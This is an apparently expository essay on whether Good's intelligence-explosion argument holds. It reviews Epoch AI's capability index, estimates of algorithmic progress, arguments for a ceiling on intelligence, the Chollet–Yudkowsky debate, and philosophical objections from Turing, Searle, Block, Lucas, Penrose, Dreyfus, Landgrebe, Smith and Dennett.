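For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve that links capability to the expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

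where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one with 150 should score 73%, one with 160 should score 88%, and one with 170 should score 95%. Each ten-point gain in capability adds less to the score than the one before. This is why an old benchmark can make progress seem to slow down, and why the index needs harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models need not have taken any test in common, as long as the tests that other models took connect them.

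*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, lists an index value of 125.8 for OpenAI's first GPT-4 (March 2023). Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists 167. The scale has no natural zero, so these values do not mean that Astra is a third more intelligent than GPT-4. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting (August 2025). The rise of 41 points is about twice the gap between those two models. It is also much too large to be measurement error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has a value of 154, with a margin of error of about 151.5 to 158.4.

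Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and put more effort into training models by trial and error. But the acceleration depends on the choice of scale. Stretching the upper half of the scale and bending the logistic curves to match would change the acceleration, but the curves would fit the scores exactly as well and Astra would still be above GPT-4.

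A more serious doubt, which also applies to human test scores, is that developers know which benchmarks their customers watch and can train models on similar tasks, much as a school can drill its pupils for an exam. Models also differ in ways that a single score doesn't show. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a programming benchmark but loses to it by 51.4% to 53.9% on one for business tasks. Which model is ahead overall depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Epoch AI plans to let users choose their own set.

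Still, training models to do well on benchmarks can hardly explain all of a rise this large across so many tests, including ones that researchers wrote after the earlier models came out. The index is good evidence that new models can solve problems better than the ones they replace. It is weaker evidence that they learn better, because a model that already knows a great deal can score well on most benchmarks without learning anything new during the test.

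### More computation and better algorithms

A developer can improve a model by using more computation to train it, or by finding a method that gets more out of the same computation. Researchers call the second kind of improvement a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and measure it by how much less computation the new method needs to match an older method's performance. Good's argument is about designers, so it matters how much of the progress came from better methods.

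Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. That is about a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. But they attributed more of the overall improvement to developers' increasing use of computation than to better algorithms.

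Suppose, for example, that a developer uses four times as much computation each year while its methods become 2.8 times as efficient. The combined effect is the same as using about 11 times as much computation with the old methods. Because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of computation, the credit should be split in proportion to the logarithms of 4 and 2.8, which gives 57% to computation and 43% to better methods.

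Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress again in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which sets out the statistical framework behind the ECI. The 2024 estimate relied on how well models predict text, while the new one uses a common capability scale to measure how much less computation a newer model needed to reach the same capability. The new estimate was higher than earlier ones, but broadly consistent with them.

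*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions what these rates mean. The 2024 work implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models to measure how much worse the models became, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The researchers found most of the remaining gain only when they compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has a small advantage over its predecessor when little computation is used, and that advantage becomes very large as computation increases. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

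If they are right, computation and algorithms can't be neatly separated, because the value of a good design depends on the size of the computer. An AI designer that discovered the next transformer might see little benefit until someone built the hardware for it. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of computation implausible even with better algorithms, because bounded computation also bounds the intelligence of each individual. That is a reason to expect a limit, but even the lower figure of almost 7,000 suggests that the limit can be a long way off, since nobody in 2012 was close to making the best use of the computers they had.

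Some of the extra computation also goes into producing each answer rather than into training. Reasoning models do better when they have more time to work. Hutter notes that many AI programs behave like this, and that this makes speed hard to separate from intelligence. A student who gets twice as long in an exam will often score higher without being any cleverer. So part of the acceleration in the index since 2024 may reflect longer thinking, which is closer to a speed explosion than to the process Good described. Extra computation in training, by contrast, produces a model that does better than one trained with less, even when both get the same time to answer.

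### Bounded intelligence

Intelligence could keep rising for a long time and still have an upper limit. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where the best possible strategy is easy to learn. In a world that consisted only of that game, nothing could be more intelligent than a player who had learned that strategy, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. No feasible computer could do this, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the limit without ever reaching it.

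Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has an upper limit too. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions given unlimited computation. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, so real machines could only approach it, as chess programs approach perfect play. Hutter says that, at face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

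But the measure has a ceiling largely because Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment. A percentage mark in an exam is bounded in the same way, however much there is to know. A small rise near the top of a bounded scale can also have large effects. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such projects, and one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. Hutter makes the same point about a society of agents close to AIXI, where a tiny advantage might decide who survives. He compares this to races won by a split second, though he admits the analogy is weak.

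He then asks where humans are on this scale. If they are far below the top, an explosion could look the same to them as it would with no ceiling. If they are close to the top, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so, at least if the machines' senses and means of action were comparable to ours. Hutter doubts that people are so close but does not rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the right goal.

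Rosenbloom has a similar worry about how much room there is for improvement. He defines each level of intelligence by an ideal that humans and machines only approximate, such as an agent that always chooses the best action given its goals, memories and what it senses. His definition of a singularity requires each generation to improve on the last by a percentage that never falls, and he says it is not clear to him that there is enough room above the human level for more than a few such generations.

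How much this matters depends on how close humans are to the ideal, which nobody knows. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last. If humans were at 80% of the ideal, the next two generations would reach 88% and 96.8%, and a third 10% improvement would exceed the ideal. If humans were at 1%, there would be room for 48 generations. Rosenbloom does not estimate where humans are, so he gives a reason to be unsure about an explosion but not much of a reason to expect it to fail.

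### Wang's hypothesis of a bound near the human level

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty suggest that intelligence has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level". The bound applies to the meta level, the general mechanism by which a system learns and adapts. They compare the measurement of intelligence to membership of a fuzzy concept, one that applies by degrees, such as "tall". A man of 1.80 metres may be tall to some degree and a man of 2.10 metres completely tall. A man of 2.30 metres has more height but is no more fully a member of the concept.

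Wang, Liu and Dougherty mainly argue that the existence of minds far below ours, such as those of mice, doesn't show that there could be minds far above ours. They say there can be many levels of intelligence below ours without there being many above. People often infer otherwise, and the three think this confuses adding skills with having a better mechanism for acquiring them. A mind above the human level in their sense would need a completely different way of thinking that was also better for adapting to the world. They can't rule this out, but they have seen no solid evidence for it.

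This is a fair complaint about the inference from mice, but the hypothesis has no more direct evidence behind it. The comparison with fuzzy concepts does not help much. By definition, nobody can be more than completely "tall", but height can keep increasing after that point. The question for Good's argument is whether minds can also keep improving after the concept fully applies.

Even if the learning mechanism has a limit, Wang, Liu and Dougherty put none on problem-solving capability. Someone with an ordinary human ability to learn who studied for a thousand years would become an extraordinary engineer. Their limit therefore rules out a succession of ever better learners, but it allows machines that design much better than any person.

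### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet raised a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a factory would not produce more if its owner only sped up the conveyor belt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

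Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which is that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that octopus and human intelligence are each specialized for that animal's own way of life.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but not the conclusion, and uses coin tosses to explain why. Someone who always gives heads a probability of 73% does perfectly with a coin that has that bias and badly with most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is 1/2 before any tosses and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule soon does well with a coin of any bias, but it can't spot a pattern such as alternating heads and tails, which a person sees at once. So a person is a more general predictor than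 Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess.

None of these methods would beat chance if every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely. A thousand heads in a row would then give no information about the next toss. But the real world has regularities, and only performance in the real world matters here. People can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because induction still works there. The theorem therefore allows one system to be more general than another in the real world.

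Chollet's claim about environments is harder to dismiss. He points to children who grew up without human contact and never acquired language, and concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve no more than a clever person does today. Yudkowsky replies that a mind may need some experience without needing a lot of it or needing it for a long time. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played far better than any human after three days.

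The example of AlphaGo Zero supports less than Yudkowsky concludes from it. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are complete and each game takes very little time or computation. A drug can't be tested this way, and often a new chip can't either. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should suppose a sharp division between Go and more general problems. One reason is that reliable feedback is often harder to get outside Go, though this is a difference of degree. A machine that can simulate the world accurately, or check its own work as it can in mathematics and much of programming, is closer to AlphaGo Zero's situation.

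Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered most, people with very high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answers with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. So a complex ability has to be nearly universal in a species before it can evolve further, and even the cleverest people have basically the same equipment as everyone else. The differences between people are therefore weak evidence of what a different design could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether any primate could reach the Moon.

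Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a single machine could do what has so far taken a civilization. Chollet expects machines more intelligent than any individual person, but he thinks only civilization as a whole can create them, and that such a machine could no more build its own superior than a single person could. He doubts the machine's ability to design a better one more than he doubts that intelligence can be improved. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that what a large group achieves together does not limit what a single agent can do. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though chess masters had collectively studied the game for centuries. In another match, Kasparov played alone against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, and won. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human brains combine. But one game between an expert and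 mostly weaker players is weak evidence about research, where different people often know different parts of the answer.

Yudkowsky's best point against Chollet is about speed. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have no extra laboratories and must still wait for their computers. He would expect them to make progress perhaps fifty times faster. The figure is a guess, but for Chollet to be right, they would have to make progress hardly any faster than now.

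### How close a ceiling would have to be

Yudkowsky accepts that the speed of light and the supply of matter limit how far intelligence can rise, but he calls it a fallacy to conclude that anything bounded must be harmless. A supernova's heat is finite, but a flame-proof suit would not protect against it. Chalmers also accepts that physics and computation impose limits, and sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to them.

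So a ceiling almost certainly exists, and it threatens different parts of Good's argument depending on its height. If it were at the level of the best human designers, no machine could design better than they do, and the argument would fail. If it were a little higher, machines could surpass people, but the succession of better machines would end after a step or two, as in the example where humans are at 80% of the ideal. If it were very high, the process might still slow down or stop, but for other reasons.

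The relevant ceiling is the one for designing intelligent machines, and the room for improvement there may differ greatly from that in other activities. People play noughts and crosses perfectly, but AlphaGo Zero showed that they were still far from perfect at Go after centuries of study. For machine design, the most direct evidence is algorithmic efficiency. If the methods of 2023 needed thousands of times less computation than those of 2012 for the same performance, the designers of 2012 were far below their ceiling. They could not have known this from their own results, and the designers of 2026 cannot tell from theirs how far below the ceiling they are.

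## Philosophical objections to calling a machine intelligent

Good's argument fails if machines can't be intelligent. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who don't. They regard the division as more philosophical than technical, but that is true of only some of the objections. Some critics accept that a machine might do everything a person does but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Others deny that a machine could do all this, a claim that a capable enough machine would disprove. Alan Turing answered early versions of both objections in the paper that introduced the Turing test.

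### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would require polling people on how they use them, which he considered an absurd way to settle the matter.

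Turing's substitute question starts from a party game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man plays alongside the machine, so the machine only has to pass for a human being.

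Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

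Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes, a standard that some language models have since met. He did not believe a machine had to pass his test to count as thinking. It might think in its own way and fail, just as a person pretending to be a computer would fail because of slow arithmetic. Failing the test wouldn't matter for Good's argument either, as long as the machine was good at designing machines.

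Turing took passing the test seriously because we judge other people in the same way. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same goes for other people. People adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it endlessly. He also compared the test to an oral exam, in which follow-up questions show whether a student has understood something or only memorised it. If a machine's sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, for example, the machine should be able to explain why a winter's day would not do.

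Turing accepted that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines can do.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. He rejects "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, but doesn't object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. He discusses a program that answers questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program answers, as a person would, that he didn't.

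Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to pass out of the room in response to the characters that come in, and they identify the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are stories and questions, or that he is passing out the answers. With enough practice, and good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The argument is then:

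1. According to strong AI, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese just because it runs that program.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He says brains think because of their causal powers, meaning what their biology enables them to do. An artificial machine with the same powers would think too, and it might be made of different materials. He compares this to the question of whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could photosynthesize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what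 it is made of.

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But they say that the whole system does, and that he is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

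This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him does. But wholes and parts often have different properties. A man may weigh 80 kilograms, for example, though his brain doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that neither can use what the other knows. Searle objects that the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which, but that is the claim the two sides disagree about.

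The story also makes the man's job look easier than it would be. If the program does a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word of its answer, a man doing one step a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce a word. Few people can have a reliable intuition about what a process on that scale would understand. This doesn't refute Searle, because his argument does not depend on speed, but it makes it harder to be sure that nothing in the room understands.

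The robot reply is that the program needs a body. If a computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to actual hamburgers, and it might then mean something. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that a program alone is enough. He also thinks a body doesn't help. If the man were inside the robot, with some of the characters coming from the camera and some of his answers moving the arms, he would still see only characters and have no idea that he was steering a robot. However, the reply is about what the robot's symbols mean. Unless the systems reply has already failed, the man's ignorance doesn't show that they mean nothing.

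Searle gives a similar answer to people who propose simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that has the same structure as the brain. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers. This objection applies directly to brain emulation, which Chalmers gives as one route to human-level AI. But Searle still doesn't deny that the simulation would produce the right answers.

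He also accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind, which his critics sometimes overlook. If a robot acted like a person over a wide range of situations, he says, people would find it rational, even irresistible, to believe that it had a mind. They should give up the belief only once they learnt that a program accounted for everything it did.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block objects to the test for a different reason. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asks whether the ability to give sensible replies to anything at all could be what intelligence is. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, and not the quality that one person has more of than another. His machine works from an enormous list:

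- A large and clever team writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would respond.
- An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
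- The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types the fourth, and so on for the hour.

This machine would give a sensible reply to anything the interrogator typed, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. So replying sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies also matters.

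Block argues that people already use the word "intelligent" in a way that depends on how behavior is produced. He describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. The man seems to play brilliantly in both games, but nobody who knew the trick would call him a genius.

Searle's argument rules out understanding in anything that only runs a program, but Block's does not. Block needs only one kind of process that produces intelligent-looking behaviour without intelligence. He says that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. He also thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

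The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber made a similar estimate in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) and found that even a table as large as the universe could cover less than a minute of conversation. A universe with a thousand times the volume would add only about 0.6 seconds, assuming that English text carries about one bit of information per character and that people converse at 200 five-letter words a minute. At those rates, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

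Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were by definition the ability to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The machine is not a contradiction, so the definition is wrong. He adds that a smaller table with some clever tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track in long conversations.

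*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets ground rules for this kind of example. The table must be complete, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and its makers must not have filled it by having conscious beings act out responses to every possible input. Block's original machine breaks the second rule, at least if the programmers think up Aunt Bertha's replies by putting themselves in her place. Plenty of intelligence would then have gone into the conversation, though years earlier. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further and argues that Block draws the wrong lesson, because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

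Block and his critics can both be right about the test, because he rejects it as a definition of intelligence and they defend it as evidence. Shieber (2006) argues that the test still works if it only has to provide statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, a change that he says makes no conceivable practical difference. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) sums up Block's worry as the possibility that a machine has just memorized its answers. Pure memorization is physically impossible in a long conversation on unexpected subjects, so a machine that passes must be doing something else. Passing doesn't show what the machine is doing, or whether Block would count it as intelligence.

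The lookup table also limits what critics can claim computers will never do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a table can handle conversations of any fixed length, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with that length. Since a table could in principle hold an hour's conversation, a critic has to argue that every program able to do so would be hopelessly inefficient, and that a giant table is close to the best possible. This is a bold claim, because human brains manage the same conversation with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue.

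### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic shows that people surpass every machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, is that any consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.) Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system S, an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when S cannot prove G. If S is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

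In outline, Lucas's argument is:

1. A machine that produces mathematical truths by following a program is equivalent to some system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce its own statement G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine.

The weak point is step 3, because a person can see only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that S is consistent, and Lucas doesn't show that people can know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Even experts are bad at judging whether much simpler systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he thought were plainly true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

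The argument also compares people, who contradict themselves, with a machine that never does. Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the damaging sense. In standard logic a contradiction lets you prove anything, but people who notice they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the claims instead of asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't show that everything a person would accept on reflection is consistent. A program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction.

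Penrose argues more carefully that mathematicians don't use a procedure they could know to be reliable, because if they did, they could see the truth of a statement that the procedure can't prove. Even if he is right, mathematicians might use a procedure that is reliable although nobody can know it, or one that is occasionally wrong. Penrose finds these possibilities implausible and concludes instead that the brain does something no computer can do, which he attributes to undiscovered quantum physics. His critics mostly expect a brain to use a procedure that is occasionally wrong.

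Turing had already answered a version of this objection based on his own theorem that, for any computer, there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. He said that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He also pointed out that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all, because another machine could answer the question the first one failed, and a third could answer the question the second one failed.

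It is easy to construct a sentence that limits Lucas in the way the Gödel sentence G limits a machine. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to him with "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

Gödel's theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Such a machine might well guess that G is true, and be right. Turing expected learning machines to be fallible as people are, because a learnt process doesn't guarantee a certain result.

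### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the early 1960s, began criticizing AI research when its leading figures expected quick success. Herbert Simon, for example, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that researchers had misunderstood skill. A beginner may follow rules, but an expert mostly doesn't. A good driver brakes at the right moment without working anything out, and people recognize a face without going through a list of features. They rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, which they get from having a body, goals and a culture. Dreyfus thought nobody could write all of this down as rules, so a program made of rules would never match a skilled person.

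Turing discusses a simpler argument of this kind, that nobody can write a rule for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might show red and green together. He agrees, but separates rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person without a complete set of rules of conduct may still obey laws of behaviour at all times, as any physical object does. To show how hard it would be to rule out such laws, Turing describes a short program he wrote that answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to work out from its answers what it would do with a new number.

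Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the programs of his time, and progress with hand-written rules was much slower than Simon expected. But a machine doesn't need an expert's intuition to play as well as the expert. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mostly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and Dreyfus was right that grandmasters don't play that way.

Dreyfus's objection has less force against systems that learn. In a neural network, the program specifies simple arithmetic and a way of adjusting millions or billions of numbers in response to examples. Programmers don't write a rule for recognizing a face, and usually nobody can find one in the finished network. In Turing's terms, the network follows laws of behaviour but need not have any rules of conduct. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of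 what was going on inside it. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be a mechanical system of this kind, and if it is, Dreyfus's arguments don't rule out building another.

In later work, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the problem of writing down rules, but doubted that they would generalize from examples as people do unless they shared our needs, emotions and sort of body. There is always more than one way to extend a set of examples, and a network may pick one that no person would. This is a real difficulty, and trained systems sometimes make mistakes that people find bizarre. Turing was less worried about bodies, and used the example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, to argue that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

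For designing machines, how well a network generalizes also matters more than whether it generalizes as people do. A network that handles problems in an unfamiliar way might do worse in a conversation about manners but better at laying out a chip.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make an argument that is meant to cover learning systems too. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) claims that machines can't equal human intelligence for mathematical reasons. In brief:

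1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
2. To give a computer the same ability, engineers would need a mathematical model of that system or of its behaviour, which the computer could then run.
3. Nobody can model complex systems of this kind accurately enough.
4. So no computer will have human-level general intelligence.

The third premise allows for rough models of complex systems, but not for models good enough to stand in for the systems themselves. A die is easy to model because a long record of past throws resembles future throws. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and societies, by contrast, take in energy, change over time, and respond to each situation according to its context, so no sample of their past behaviour represents what comes next. A machine that learns from examples would therefore go wrong when new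 situations differed from those examples. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can far outperform people at tasks that mathematics describes well.

Much of the world does resist exact modelling, and weather forecasts still fail after a couple of weeks. The premise that building an intelligent machine requires an exact model of intelligence is more doubtful. Evolution produced brains without a model, and aircraft engineers did not have to model a pigeon. Turing allowed for machines whose makers can't describe how they work, because the makers arrived at the design largely by experiment. An accurate copy of the human brain may well be impossible, but a machine only needs to do the same job, and it can do so in a different way.

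Landgrebe and Smith answer that the difficulty lies in the task itself, because open-ended situations are complex whatever method the machine uses. Their claim is therefore testable, and one test has gone badly for them. They devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language, but language models now hold long conversations on subjects their developers never planned for. A defender could reply that these models still fail when a conversation goes far enough beyond their training, but people also do badly in situations unlike anything they know. Landgrebe and Smith need a reason to think that evolution produced a way of coping with novelty that engineers can't find. The complexity of the world is not such a reason, since humans evolved in that same world.

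### The intentional stance and the performance reading

Daniel Dennett rejects the idea that a mind is something extra behind a performance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. In the physical stance, you trace the currents in its circuits. In the design stance, you rely on what its parts are designed to do. In the intentional stance, you assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, work out the best move, and expect it to make that one. Against a good chess program, a human opponent only has time for the intentional stance.

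Dennett holds that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it will do, over a wide range of situations, then it really has them, because there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way. He imagines Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers, but without the idea that the broker wants to buy shares, they would miss a real pattern, which is that many different movements would have placed the same order.

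Searle thinks this sort of view attributes minds to too many things. He quotes the AI researcher John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and says that a theory with this consequence refutes itself. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very simple case of something with beliefs, and thinks it differs from us in degree. Block's machine is a more serious problem for him. The best way to predict its replies would be to treat it as Aunt Bertha, with all her opinions, but it would just be looking up sentences in a list.

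Good's argument doesn't depend on whether machines can understand anything or be conscious. It works with the performance reading of "intelligent", on which a system counts as intelligent because of what it can do. Chalmers stipulates this reading, although he thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the same mental life. Dennett would say the performance reading leaves nothing out, and Searle would say it leaves out the mind, but both can use it to ask what happens when machines design machines.

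### Whether performance is enough for Good's argument

Suppose Searle is right, and a machine that designs chips and writes programs better than any engineer understands neither. A factory can still make the chips, a computer can still run the programs, and the next machine will still be better than the last. Searle compares simulated thought to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated engineer would give real designs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation", but an as-if calculation that gets the right answer is just as useful for building a bridge.

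At least one process can design well without understanding. Natural selection involves no understanding, but it produced brains that can do physics. It took hundreds of millions of years, so it isn't evidence that design without understanding can be fast. If good design did require understanding, a machine without it would produce bad designs, and people would find out by looking at them. Searle can't argue that a machine would fail in this way, because his Chinese room argument assumes that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker.

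The performance has to be a lasting ability, since a machine that produced one brilliant design by luck could not be expected to start a chain of improvements. It also has to be the machine's own. Block's lookup table could offer only designs that its programmers had already put there, so it could never take them beyond what they knew and could not be the machine that Good describes. (A table filled by chance with superhuman designs is logically possible, but too unlikely to plan for.) In practice, then, a machine that keeps surpassing its makers is not the kind that Block calls unintelligent.

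The performance reading leaves out consciousness, which matters in judging whether an intelligence explosion would be a triumph or a disaster. If Searle is right, the explosion might leave a world full of brilliant technology in which no one is conscious. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind would also be true only of what they can do. But this doesn't affect his reasoning from one machine to the next.

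| Objection | What it would show if it were sound | Effect on Good's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Running a program is not enough for understanding | None |
| Block | Giving sensible replies is not enough for intelligence | None |
| Lucas and Penrose | No computer can match people at recognizing certain mathematical truths | Rules out a computer that beats people at everything, but not one that designs better machines |
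| Dreyfus | Explicit rules can't reproduce skill | Stops machines that depend on written rules, but not machines that learn |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No computer can match people in open-ended situations | Stops the argument if designing better machines is open-ended in this sense |

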